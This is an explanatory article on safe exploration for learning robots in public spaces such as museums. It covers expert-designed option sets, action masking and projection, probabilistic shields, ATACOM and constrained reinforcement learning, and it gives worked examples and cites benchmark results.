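# Restricting a learning robot to expert-designed behaviours in public places: effects on safety and learning

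## What is an expert-designed action space, and how does a robot learn within one?

An expert-designed action space is a limited set of behaviours, or of adjustable settings for behaviours, that people design and check before they deploy a learning robot. The robot's learning algorithm can choose only from that set. This approach lies between a raw action space, in which the algorithm sends commands directly to motors, lights and speakers, and pre-scripted behaviour, which designers fix in advance and experience does not change. In an expert-designed space, the robot learns only the choices its designers left open: which approved behaviour to use in each situation, and perhaps how fast or how loudly to perform it.

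A robot that learns by trial and error must try actions whose results it does not know. In museums, shopping malls, stations and plazas, it tries them on people who came for other reasons, which gives roboticists a particular reason to consider restricting what it can do. Safe exploration means learning in this way without causing unacceptable harm, both during the learning and afterwards. Restricting the action space is one way to achieve this, but it works only under fairly demanding conditions, which are hard to state without first knowing how the learner works and what "harm" covers.

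### A robot that greets visitors

In reinforcement learning, a learner finds out by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Akalin and Loutfi (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, survey its use on physical robots that interact with people and contrast it with methods that learn from a collection of correct answers. A reinforcement learner instead gets only an occasional number scoring what it has already done.

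A museum might place a robot near its entrance to greet visitors. The robot's software might read the sensors once a second and describe the situation, for example as two people facing the robot from about three metres away. This description is the state. The robot then takes an action, such as waving. The reward is the number that the learning algorithm is designed to maximise, which could be one point for every second that a visitor keeps facing the robot. The policy is the rule the robot uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule.

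The state and the reward only approximate what the museum cares about. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a robot often cannot observe the true state and has to infer it from its sensors. For example, a camera can detect that a visitor is facing the robot, but not that the visitor has a train to catch. As for the reward, Akalin and Loutfi note that the goal in social robotics is less clear than in a video game, where the score defines it. The robots in their survey learned from signals such as smiles, laughter, a user's discomfort, and estimates of engagement, which is how much a person attends to and takes part in an interaction.

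Rewards can also come well after the action that led to them. A quiet greeting may bring no reward for two seconds and then lead to a long conversation. Learners usually handle this with a discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a point counts as 1 if it comes at once, 0.9 one step later, and 0.81 two steps later. For each state s and action a, the learner keeps an estimate, Q(s,a), of the total discounted reward it can expect if it takes a in s and chooses as well as it can from then on.

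A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out that its other estimates were wrong, so it has to explore. Under a common scheme, ε-greedy selection, the robot usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it picks at random from all the available actions. With five actions and an ε of 0.1, it takes the top-ranked action 92 per cent of the time (90 per cent outright, plus a fifth of the random picks) and each of the others 2 per cent of the time. Over a day of 500 greetings, it would test lower-ranked greetings on about forty visitors.

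### What the public changes

In a laboratory, the experimenter can choose the people, brief them and start each trial from the same position. Little of this is possible in public spaces. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) draws on 42 years of combined experience with such deployments and describes sites with broad access that are largely outside the researcher's control. Many encounters are very brief and never repeat, often with people who share the space with the robot but never meant to interact with it. Nobody has trained these people or told them what the robot can do.

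Conditions at the site also change. During one deployment in a university rotunda, the robot's handlers noticed that on a rainy day people stood around inside instead of passing through. The same greeting then earns more reward because of the weather, but unless the state includes the weather, the robot attributes the extra reward to the greeting.

People also arrive in groups, whose members can react differently to a robot. *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (Bu, Fischer and Ju, 2025) analysed 274 encounters with two remote-controlled trash barrels in a New York plaza used by people of all ages, and included interviews with 65 individuals or groups. If a child runs up delighted while a parent tries to leave, a reward that counts faces will record the encounter as a success.

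Consent is also weaker in public places than in a laboratory. Bu's team put up no notices, to avoid priming people, and asked for consent after the interaction. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), a study with 15.5 hours in the field, obtained verbal consent for interviews but did not seek it from passers-by whom the cameras caught incidentally. *Behavioral Assessment of a Humanoid Robot When Attracting Pedestrians in a Mall*, a study in Japan, used a notice board and let people opt out. These practices are accepted, and ethics committees reviewed the latter two studies, but the consent covered recordings and interviews. Exploration calls for further consent, because the robot chooses some of its actions to find out how a person will react.

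A robot that learns by trial and error also has to reset the situation between attempts. Ibarz and colleagues describe a robot that learned to fit a block into a shape-sorting cube. It held the cube in its other hand, so it could reposition the cube for each attempt. Tasks of that sort took a few hundred trials, or two to three hours. A robot learning to greet visitors cannot fully reset the situation, because a visitor who comes in again will remember the first greeting. Simulation could provide unlimited new visitors at high speed, but it needs a predictive model of human behaviour and social norms, which Akalin and Loutfi regard as very difficult to build. They add that long learning sessions tire users, who then lose interest.

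Experience with the public is scarce as well as risky, which gives designers a reason besides safety to restrict a robot's behaviours. A robot with fewer behaviours to try needs fewer visitors to try them on. In their review *Discovering Temporal Structure*, Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) find that structure supplied by human experts can greatly ease exploration and learning, but hampers learning when it fits the environment badly.

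### Options: behaviours as units of choice

"Wave and say hello" lasts several seconds and involves hundreds of motor commands. To let a learner choose it as one thing, the theory needs a way to treat a stretch of behaviour like a single action. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) supplied the standard one in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. They call the packaged behaviour an option and define it as a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩:

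- I, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- π, the option's policy, gives the probability of each low-level action in each state while the option runs.
- β, the termination condition, gives for each state the probability that the option stops there.

Their example from robotics is a handcrafted routine for docking with a battery charger. It may start only where the charger is in sight, and it stops when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. For the museum's greeting, I could contain the states in which someone stands between 1.5 and 4 metres away and faces the robot. The policy π would raise the arm, play the words and lower the arm. The stopping rule β would equal 1 once the arm is down or as soon as anyone comes within a metre, and 0 otherwise. If the designers also want the greeting to stop after ten seconds, the stopping rule must depend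 on elapsed time as well as the present state, which the framework allows in what it calls semi-Markov options.

A single motor command also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step, so the same mathematics covers a raw action space, a set of designed behaviours, or a mixture of the two. An action space is expert-designed when the designers have left the raw commands out. The robot observes state s, picks one of the options whose initiation set contains s, lets it run until it stops in some new state s′, and picks again.

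Each time an option stops, the learner revises its estimate of what that option was worth:

Q(s,o) ← Q(s,o) + α[R + γ^k max Q(s′,o′) − Q(s,o)]

Here o is the option, k is the number of time steps it took, R is the discounted reward collected during those steps, and α is the step size, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The maximum is over the options o′ that may start in s′. The term in brackets is the new estimate of the option's value based on this experience, minus the old estimate.

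Suppose two visitors face the robot, the current estimate for "greet" in that state is 2.0, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. The greeting takes three steps and brings rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so R = 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.52. The visitors have come closer, and in this new state the best available option has an estimated value of 4.0, which is discounted over the three steps to 0.9³ × 4.0 = 2.916. The sum of R and this discounted value is 5.436, which exceeds the old estimate by 3.436. Multiplying this difference by α gives about 0.34, so the new estimate for "greet" is 2.34.

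The exponent k lets the rule compare behaviours of different lengths by discounting future reward more after longer ones. A slow behaviour therefore needs a larger R or a better outcome to reach the same estimate as a fast one. If the greeting had taken ten steps, with the same R and outcome, future reward would have contributed only 0.349 × 4.0 = 1.395, and the estimate would have risen to about 2.19.

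Under conditions like those for ordinary one-step learning, the estimates converge on the correct values for the best policy that uses only the options in the set. That policy may be worse than the best possible one, and no amount of experience will lead the learner to use anything outside the set.

The rule also treats an option as a single unit, so if a visitor flinches in the second step of the greeting, the flinch affects learning only if the reward reflects it or if it changes the state in which the greeting ends. In intra-option learning, which *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions* (2025) describes as an improvement on this rule, the learner also updates its estimates while the option is still running. Sutton and colleagues show that a robot can also do better by comparing the value of continuing with the value of switching at every step, and interrupting the option when switching looks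 better. This kind of interruption needs some care around the public because it depends on learned estimates, which may be wrong. A stopping rule that designers wrote into β doesn't depend on those estimates, so it works equally well from the first day.

*DynoPlan* (Angelov, Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2019) applies the triple to a two-armed robot that puts a gear on a peg while a human operator might come near. The robot had four options, some hand-designed and some wholly or partly learned: pick up the gear, move the arm quickly, move the arm cautiously while avoiding people, and insert the gear. The stopping rule for the first two depended on how close a person was. The paper proposes assessing safety by examining where each option may start. In the experiment, however, every option could formally start from any arrangement of the joints, so the initiation sets ruled nothing out. The researchers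 instead estimated each option's proper region from ten demonstrations, but they defined these regions by joint angles, which contain no information about where a person stands. Designers can put a safeguard in any of the triple's three parts, but using the triple does not guarantee that there is one.

### Three ways to restrict the choice

The simplest restriction is a list of permitted behaviours. Say the museum gives its robot five: wait, turn to face someone, greet, approach, and back away. If the software sorts situations into twelve states, the learner has at most sixty values to estimate. A raw action space for a robot with ten motors and twenty command levels for each would offer about ten trillion combinations at every time step, and no engineer will have looked at more than a few of them. The learner still has to decide which behaviour suits which state. Sutton and colleagues observe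 that a robot with ready-made controllers for moving its joints, picking up objects and searching by sight may still face a hard problem in coordinating them. The learner cannot improve the behaviours themselves. If the greeting is too loud for the room, the robot can only greet less often. People can also read a list of behaviours. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a robot that reaches the stairs and then descends to the first floor, a sequence that an observer can follow and correct far more easily than a record of the forces at its joints.

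Designers can instead fix a behaviour but let the robot learn some of its settings within set ranges. The museum's robot always approaches in the same way, for instance, but it may learn a speed between 0.2 and 0.6 metres per second, a stopping distance between 1.2 and 2.5 metres, and a volume within set limits. If the algorithm proposes 0.7 metres per second, the software reduces it to 0.6. The robot can then correct problems of degree, such as a greeting that is too loud. However, designers can no longer test everything the robot might do. They can test the eight combinations of minimum and maximum settings, but there are infinitely many in between, and for those they need an argument that nothing worse happens. Choosing each range separately also permits every combination of settings within those ranges. Full speed may be harmless with a stopping distance of 2.5 metres but alarming with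 1.2, in which case the designers need another rule that links the two settings.

Limits on continuous movement have worked well where the surroundings were equally limited. Ibarz and colleagues report on robots that learned to push and pick up objects in a bin. The action space kept the arm inside the bin, and tilted edges kept the objects there, so the robots could gather experience unattended. A museum can similarly confine its robot to a corner of the hall, but it has no equivalent way to control where visitors go.

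The third kind of restriction limits the order of behaviours. Suppose the museum keeps its five behaviours and adds rules about which may follow which. After waiting, the robot may wait again or turn to face someone. After turning, it may greet the person or go back to waiting, and after greeting, it may approach or go back to waiting. After an approach, it must back away and then wait. These rules reduce the possible sequences for a waiting robot's next three behaviours from 125 to eight. Only one of the eight includes an approach, which comes after the robot has turned towards the visitor and said hello. The learner still controls the timing and whether to go a step further or drop back, but it can't discover that some visitors would have liked the robot to stay and talk.

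In the options framework, rules about the order of behaviours are conditions on where an option may start, provided that the state includes a record of the previous behaviour. Programmers often enforce these rules by action masking, which removes choices that are forbidden in the current situation. The masking must also apply in the update rule, so that the maximum over o′ covers only permitted options. Otherwise, the robot would value a state for options that are forbidden there. Designers can combine all three restrictions, giving the robot a short list of behaviours, a few of them with adjustable settings, and a set of rules about their order.

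### Injury, startle and surprise

"Safe" can refer to avoiding at least three bad outcomes, so whether any of these restrictions makes the robot safe depends on which outcome is meant.

Physical injury is the kind of harm with the most developed measures. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) follow machinery-safety usage, in which harm means physical injury or damage to health, and risk combines the severity of harm with its probability. For contact they define a margin, 1 − F/F_max, where F is the force of the contact and F_max is the largest force allowable in that context. If the limit is 100 newtons, a contact of 60 newtons leaves a margin of 0.4, and one of 120 newtons gives −0.2, which is a violation. F_max is hard to set because acceptable limits depend on the person and the part of the body. A greeting that passes a test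 with adult staff may still be unsafe for a toddler whose head is level with the robot's hand. Sometimes the choice of robot body restricts behaviour before any software is written. Bu and colleagues first proposed mobile chairs for their plaza, but these might have been a hazard to the public. The plaza's owner favoured trash barrels, partly because people can use them without touching them.

A robot can startle or annoy people without touching them, and a count of injuries would miss this. Pagliarani's team note that close, rapid approaches can trigger an involuntary startle. Liang and colleagues cite earlier field observations of passers-by who startled and dodged when a robot halted abruptly, so an emergency stop meant to prevent a collision can also startle people. One person in the New York plaza found it startling to see the barrels with nobody beside them, which no change to the robots'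 movements would have prevented. *In the Wild HRI Scenario* describes a robot that annoyed people by approaching them without warning. Thirteen people declined to interact with it, and the occupants of one office became very angry when it appeared in their doorway.

The last outcome, distinct from the other two, is unpredictability, where people cannot tell what the robot will do next. Pagliarani and colleagues observe that people may find a robot hard to anticipate even when its contact forces are limited, and that a perfectly predictable robot may still hurt someone. Unpredictability also adds to the physical risk, since people who misread a robot may step into its path or put a hand in the wrong place.

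### Predictable to whom?

Designers often consider predictability the main benefit of a restricted action space, and it does benefit them, because they know every behaviour on the list. They can test each behaviour in every state beforehand (sixty tests in the museum's case) and say with some confidence that the robot will never do anything else. But they don't know which behaviour the robot will favour next month, because that depends on visitors it has not yet met.

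A visitor does not know that the robot chooses from a fixed list of behaviours, and has to guess the next one from the last few seconds. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if it lets the observer infer the goal quickly and confidently. The first inference goes from goal to motion and the second from motion to goal, and the two properties can conflict. When two objects stand side by side, a hand that reaches straight for one of them moves as expected, but for a while nobody can tell which one it is reaching for. A hand that swings wide shows its target sooner, but moves in a way that nobody expected. Designers of a greeting robot face the same choice when they decide how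 it should set off towards one visitor in a group.

People also differ in what they expect a robot to do. *Remember me* reports reactions to an industrial robot with holonomic drive, which let it move in any direction without turning first. Of 82 participants, 32 noticed this. Some of them thought it interesting and efficient, while others found the robot's movements unpredictable and irritating, especially because its wheels did not turn when it changed direction. The engineers presumably knew what the drive would do. Testing a behaviour beforehand shows designers what the robot will do, but not what strangers will expect unless strangers take part in the test.

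Learning widens the gap between the two kinds of predictability. Exploration requires some random choices, which a bystander can't predict from the situation, so even a visitor who has watched the robot for ten minutes will sometimes guess wrong. A regular visitor may also find that the policy has changed since last week. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot's motion become more predictable as uncertainty grows. An ε-greedy learner that starts from equal estimates does roughly the reverse, because on its first morning in the museum, when it has the least data, it chooses among the permitted behaviours with equal probability.

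## When does a restricted set make exploration safe?

Choosing at random among permitted behaviours can be entirely safe. A short proof shows this, and it rests on the behaviours alone, whatever method the robot uses to choose between them. The designers begin by marking out the safe states, meaning those in which nothing they count as harm is happening. They then need to establish three premises:

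1. Any option that starts within its initiation set passes only through safe states until it stops.
2. Wherever an option can stop, at least one option on the list may start.
3. The robot begins the day in a state where at least one option may start.

The robot first chooses an option that is allowed to start in its current state. Whichever option it picks, the robot passes only through safe states and stops where another option is allowed to start. The next choice is therefore safe for the same reason, and so is every later one. This argument doesn't depend on rewards or value estimates, so it holds for a random policy, a trained one, and even one that has learned something foolish from a bad reward.

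Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues prove a version of the safety result for single actions in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their safety function φ(s,a) equals 1 only if every state that action a might lead to from state s is safe and offers at least one action for which φ is 1. Safety then follows by induction, as it does for options.

Wherever one behaviour stops, another must be permitted to start, a premise that is easy to overlook. The museum robot's "approach" may end 1.2 metres from a visitor, after which the robot should back away. If a school group has closed in behind it, backing away is no longer permitted, so the list must contain another behaviour that can start there. Most designs therefore need a behaviour that is available everywhere, usually standing still. Designers have to check this behaviour too, because a robot may be unsafe standing in front of an emergency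 exit or with its hand at the height of a child's eyes.

Two of the refinements described earlier make the conditions for safety harder to meet. If the robot learns each behaviour's settings as well as which behaviour to choose, every behaviour must stay safe for every permitted combination of settings. If the robot can interrupt a behaviour whenever switching looks better, that behaviour can stop at any point, so another must be able to start from there, even if the arm is half raised.

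### Where the premises fail

The proof applies to the robot's actual state, but the software checks initiation sets against the state that the sensors report. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the two agree to within known bounds, and they point out that someone must therefore verify the perception system as well. Designers can allow for a bounded error by adding a margin. If the greeting may start with a visitor between 1.5 and 4 metres away, and the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.2 metres, they permit it only for readings between 1.7 and 3.8 metres. Such margins do not protect a toddler whom the camera fails to detect.

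People also move while a behaviour is running. In the three seconds of a greeting, a visitor walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 4.2 metres, so their distance at the start is a poor guide to their distance at the end. The stopping rule was meant to deal with this by ending the greeting when anyone comes within a metre. If the arm takes half a second to stop, an adult walking towards it covers 0.7 metres in that time and ends up 0.3 metres away. A child running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres, so they would reach the arm before it stopped.

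To show that the permitted behaviours are safe around people, designers need an upper limit on how fast people move, and must then check the worst case within it. Verification methods usually do this by computing a set that contains every state the system might reach. In a crowded hall that set grows quickly, and standing still may soon be the only behaviour that passes the check. Krasowski and colleagues report that engineers often weaken the requirement in practice, so that a collision doesn't count as a violation if somebody else causes it and the robot could not avoid it. This makes proofs possible, but it doesn't protect a child who runs into the robot.

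Behaviours that are harmless one at a time can also do harm in sequence. One greeting is a minor disturbance, but eight would annoy a visitor who is trying to read a label. The problem is that the definition of a safe state leaves out how often the robot has greeted the same person. Designers can add a count of recent greetings to the state and forbid a third greeting within five minutes. The robot must then recognise people it has already greeted, and if the count has three possible values, the learner must distinguish 36 situations in the museum instead of twelve.

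A safety proof covers only what the designers counted as harm, so the hardest failures to repair are harms that nobody thought of. A flawless proof that a robot will avoid collisions does not rule out that it will startle people. Krasowski and colleagues find that most published safety specifications require a system either to stay stable or to reach a goal without entering a forbidden region. Much of what annoys or frightens people in public fits neither kind.

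### Small failure rates

In practice the premises will nearly always hold, but rare failures add up over many executions. Suppose that one execution in 10,000 is unsafe and that the robot executes 3,000 behaviours a day. The chance of at least one unsafe event is then 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent, in a day and 88 per cent over a week. To bring the chance down to 1 per cent over a year of 300 opening days, the designers would need a failure rate of about one in 90 million executions.

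Testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one in 90 million. If a behaviour fails once in 10,000 executions, a run of 30,000 trials will show no failure about 5 per cent of the time, so 30,000 failure-free trials are fair evidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000. The museum's robot could complete them in ten days. Equally good evidence for one in 90 million would take about 270 million failure-free trials, which the robot would need some 300 years of museum opening days to complete.

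These figures hold only if failures are independent, and often they won't be. For example, low winter sun might blind a camera and cause several failures in one afternoon, with none for the rest of the month. At the same average rate, failures that cluster like this happen on fewer days, with more of them on each of those days.

If behaviours can fail, safety again depends on the robot's policy. Suppose that only "approach" fails, once in 2,000 executions, and that all five behaviours are always available. A robot that chooses among them with equal probability executes "approach" 600 times a day, and the daily chance of an unsafe event is again about 26 per cent. If the robot then learns that "approach" earns the most reward and chooses it 92 per cent of the time, it executes it 2,760 times a day and the chance rises to 75 per cent.

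Limiting the risk of each choice doesn't limit the total risk of a run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) studies shields, software components that block or replace a learner's unsafe choices. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the usual mathematical model of states, actions and chance.) When the permitted risk is zero, a shield that checks each choice separately keeps the whole run safe and never interferes with a safe policy. When some risk is permitted, this no longer holds. In one of the paper's examples, a policy can take a 10 per cent risk three times, for a total risk of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 per cent.

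They also prove that, for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose the limit is 50 per cent and a coin toss sends the robot into one of two rooms. Each room offers a harmless action and an action that always ends badly. A policy that takes the bad action in only one room has a risk of 50 per cent, which is acceptable, while a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 100 per cent. When the robot is about to take the bad action in one room, the shield cannot use what the robot would have done in the other to decide whether to block it. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with an acceptable policy, and if it allows the bad action in both rooms, it fails to enforce the limit.

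The solution is to decide in advance where to allow risk, for example by permitting the bad action only in the left-hand room. Heck and colleagues build such shields gradually from a log of what the learner has tried. The shield blocks a new risky choice the first time, then permits it from the next episode onwards if the total risk stays within the limit. Updating the shield during an episode would break the guarantee, so a museum using this method might update it overnight.

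### Checking each action

With designed options, experts decide which behaviours are safe before the robot meets anyone. Several other methods give the robot a larger action space and check or modify each action as the robot chooses it. The methods differ in what designers must know in advance and in the benefits they provide.

| Method | What designers must know in advance | What they get |
|---|---|---|
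| Action masking | Which actions are safe in each state, for enough actions to leave a real choice | The learner selects only verified actions |
| Action replacement | How to test a proposed action, and one safe action for every state | The robot executes only verified actions |
| Action projection | Safety constraints that a computer can optimise over, and a measure of distance between actions | The robot executes the verified action nearest to the proposed one |
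| Shield from a formal model | How likely each action is to lead to each safety-relevant state, what counts as harm, and how much risk to permit | With no permitted risk, no harm as far as the model is right; otherwise a limit on the risk of each choice |
| ATACOM | Smooth constraint functions, the robot's equations of motion, and the positions and velocities of people nearby | Motion that respects the constraints from moment to moment, apart from errors in perception, timing and motor control |

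The speed setting from earlier shows how the first three differ. Suppose the full range is 0 to 0.8 metres per second, only speeds between 0.2 and 0.6 are safe at the moment, and the learner again proposes 0.7. Projection cuts this to 0.6, as before. Replacement substitutes a random safe speed or a fixed fallback, such as 0.2. Masking keeps the learner from proposing 0.7 at all. For a continuous setting, Krasowski and colleagues do this by rescaling the full range to fit the safe one, so what would have been 0.7 becomes 0.55. Their formula also changes safe proposals, so 0.5 becomes 0.45.

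Masking suits a short list of behaviours because the software can check all five in every state. Projection makes little sense there, since no behaviour is the "nearest" one to a greeting. The work of masking grows in proportion to the number of actions. For large or continuous action spaces, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that correcting an action after the learner has chosen it often takes less computation, because the software has to find only one safe action.

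However, correcting the robot's actions can slow or stall its learning. Under projection, proposals of 0.65, 0.7 and 0.8 all become 0.6 and earn the same reward, so the robot cannot learn that 0.65 was closer to acceptable. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. It does not make the robot less safe.

#### Shields from a formal model

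Masking and replacement both need a safety test, and one way to get it is to compute it from an explicit model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software for doing this. The user supplies a model of the safety-relevant part of the environment, a formal statement of what must never happen, a risk threshold, and a function that translates sensor readings into states of the model. For each action in each state, the software computes the probability of harm if the robot takes that action and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. It permits the actions whose risk is within the threshold. If there are none, it permits the least risky ones, so the robot always has an available action, but the risk then exceeds the threshold. The threshold also applies to each choice separately, so risk can still add up over repeated choices.

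Pranger and Könighofer tested their shields in two small grid worlds, with five training runs for each setting. In one, the learner had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a fixed 10 per cent chance of slipping in the direction the tile sloped. With the shield's risk threshold set at 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent, the learner earned high rewards early and fell in only a few times. Without a shield, it reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other world, the learner had to avoid a patrolling opponent. The shield permitted no risk and assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move for the learner. The shielded learner persistently avoided the opponent, while the unshielded one never learned to.

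Assuming the worst of everyone nearby suits a public place because it doesn't require predicting how visitors will behave, but it would be very restrictive in a crowd. The grid worlds also avoid the main difficulty, obtaining a model, because the software generated one automatically from the game's rules. Nobody can do that for a museum hall, and the current version works only for small state spaces.

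When designers have no such model, the robot can try to learn one. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps revising the shield as data come in. To collect those data, the learner has to try actions that the shield currently blocks as well as those it allows, and the paper acknowledges a trade-off between safety and exploration. In a public place, this exploration could endanger people, which is the problem the restricted set was meant to solve.

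#### Acting along a surface

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", reshapes the action space itself. Designers write each constraint as a function that must not rise above zero. To keep the robot at least 1.2 metres from a visitor at distance d, for example, they require 1.2 − d ≤ 0. The method then adds a slack variable μ that takes up the unused margin:

1.2 − d + ½μ² = 0

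The pairs (d, μ) that satisfy this equation form a curve. With many joints and constraints, the solutions form a surface called the constraint manifold. The learner's actions become directions along that surface, so the constraints hold whatever it tries. With the slack variable above and m metres of margin left, the robot carries out a fraction 2m/(1 + 2m) of a command to drive towards the visitor. This fraction is 80 per cent with two metres of margin, 50 per cent with half a metre, 9 per cent with five centimetres, and zero at the limit.

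Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, extended the method to wheeled robots and moving surroundings. Their slack variable leaves commands almost unchanged when the robot is far from a limit. If a person steps forward, the formula adds a compensating movement, which requires knowing the person's velocity. A neural network estimates the distance to the person's body.

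In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot to carry a cup of water past a person whose movements came from about 18,000 motion-capture samples. The robot collided 9.2 ± 8.11 times over 2 million training steps, or about once every 217,000 steps. Collisions were very rare, but they still happened even in a simulation where the software had everyone's exact position.

Liu and colleagues then moved the trained policy to a real robot and ran 25 trials beside a person who had been told to ignore it. There were no collisions, and 96 per cent of the trials ended without a spill (the trials used sugar instead of water). The result is encouraging, but even with a true collision rate of 11 per cent, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no collisions in 25 trials. The robot was also no longer learning, and it relied on a motion-capture system to locate the person. They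 say that the method needs "perfect perception" and that training a real robot this way from scratch is still impractical.

The experiment suggests how a learned behaviour could join a list of approved ones. Carrying a cup past someone is an option whose policy came from training rather than from an engineer. If the designers freeze that policy, they can test it like any other behaviour, though a neural network is harder to inspect than a hand-written routine. If the policy keeps changing in use, their tests soon go out of date, and a check has to run inside the option at every step. ATACOM, which stayed active in the real trials, could provide this check, but only for constraints that someone had written down.

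### Learning from harm

A simpler approach, and the most common in safe reinforcement learning, is to reduce the reward whenever the robot does harm and let it work out what to avoid. Krasowski and colleagues observe that this requires no model of the robot or its surroundings, which makes it attractive where unsafe actions do little damage. But the robot is free to try any action, and it learns which ones to avoid by taking them and being penalised.

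Suppose the museum subtracts 10 points whenever a greeting makes a visitor flinch, and in one situation the robot estimates the value of greeting at 2.0 and of waiting at 1.5. With a step size of 0.1, and ignoring later rewards, one flinch lowers the estimate for greeting to 2.0 + 0.1 × (−10 − 2.0) = 0.8, and the robot starts to prefer waiting. If it keeps a separate estimate for each situation, it will have to frighten at least one more visitor in every other situation where greeting frightens people before it learns this there too.

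The lesson may not last, either. If only one greeting in a hundred causes a flinch, which loses 10 points, and the rest earn 2 points, greeting is worth 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.88 points on average. That is still more than waiting earns, so a learner with accurate estimates will keep greeting visitors and frightening some of them. It would prefer waiting only if the penalty exceeded 48 points. Somebody at the museum therefore has to decide how large the penalty for frightening a visitor should be relative to the reward for a smile, because the robot's choice depends on both.

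Constrained reinforcement learning avoids having to weigh harm against reward by measuring the two separately. The learner maximises expected reward subject to a limit d on expected cost, where cost might be the number of frightened visitors. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many such algorithms are safe only once they have converged, and may exceed the limit while learning.

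Their own algorithm is designed to stay within the limit in every episode. It draws several possible models of how the robot and its surroundings behave, all consistent with the data so far, and accepts a policy only if it stays within the limit under all of them. As data accumulate, the models become more alike and the algorithm can accept less cautious policies. The guarantee holds with high probability, but it applies to an average. If each frightened visitor counts as 1 towards the limit, an episode lasts a day and the limit is 0.1, the robot could still frighten an average of one visitor every ten days.

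Safe exploration requires considerable prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues call it "generally ill-posed" without such knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe if anything could happen next. They assume a prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one starting policy that is safe, with some margin, for everything within that bound. An engineer could plausibly supply these for a motor or a set of wheels. For museum visitors, an engineer would need a model of their behaviour, which is very hard to build, and a bound on how far real people might depart from it.

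### Benchmarks

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) that could move only in a vertical plane. They trained five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, and gave all three methods the same set of safe states. The protected learners never violated the safety conditions, as expected from the proof. The unprotected learners violated them during training, and some continued to do so after their performance had levelled off. In 30 test flights of the trained quadrotor controllers, three of the five unprotected algorithms had mean violation rates between 0.94 and 0.96. A fourth had no violations in these tests despite having some during training, so a lack of violations after training is weak evidence that the training itself was safe.

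Replacement earned the highest reward on average, but the ranking varied with the algorithm. In test flights with the discrete version of PPO, a widely used algorithm, the mean reward was −0.13 with random replacement, −0.25 with masking and −0.34 with projection (closer to zero is better). With the continuous version, projection did best at −0.31, followed by replacement at −0.39 and masking at −0.43. The standard deviations ranged from 0.06 to 0.16, which means many of the gaps between methods are no larger than the ordinary variation between flights. The evidence that all three methods prevented violations is much stronger than the evidence for their ranking.

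A small penalty each time the safeguard intervened gave the best results for both replacement and projection. Unlike a penalty for harm, this one applies to actions that the learner proposed but the robot never carried out, so the learner can learn to stay away from the limits without anyone being harmed.

Later work has concentrated on projection. Markgraf and colleagues compared putting the safeguard outside the learner, as part of the world it acts on, with putting it inside the policy, where the learning algorithm can take the correction into account directly. They used four simulated tasks, two algorithms and seven training runs per setting. The placement made no difference with A2C, but with TD3 the outside version clearly did better on three of the four tasks, because action aliasing kept some of the inside runs from converging. Adding a suitable penalty to each version let the inside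 one match or outperform the outside one, at 3 to 12 times the computing time. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that unmodified safeguards lowered performance even where the best action was safe, and that projection with an added regularisation term restored it to the level of unprotected training.

None of these benchmarks involved people. Krasowski and colleagues searched 620 papers, found 47 that offered hard guarantees during learning, and noted how few had been used in the real world. Markgraf and colleagues had a simulated vehicle find the shortest route around obstacles, which is probably the task most like the museum's. The best safe route runs along the edge of what is permitted, and with A2C the penalties that had helped on the other three tasks slightly lowered performance. A robot that greets people has a similar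 problem, because it has to approach the same visitors it must not crowd.

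## What does the restriction cost in learned performance?

A restricted robot can never use a greeting that its designers left off the list, but it needs fewer visitors to find the best greeting on the list. Which effect is larger depends heavily on how long the robot is used.

### A permanent loss and a temporary one

The usual measure of what learning costs is regret, which is the reward that the best possible policy would have collected minus the reward that the learner did collect. For a robot that chooses among options (packaged behaviours), Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, prove that regret splits into two parts:

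regret = L + T(ρ − ρ_O)

T is the number of time steps, ρ is the average reward per step under the best policy overall, and ρ_O is the average under the best policy that uses only the options in the set. L is the robot's regret relative to that restricted policy.

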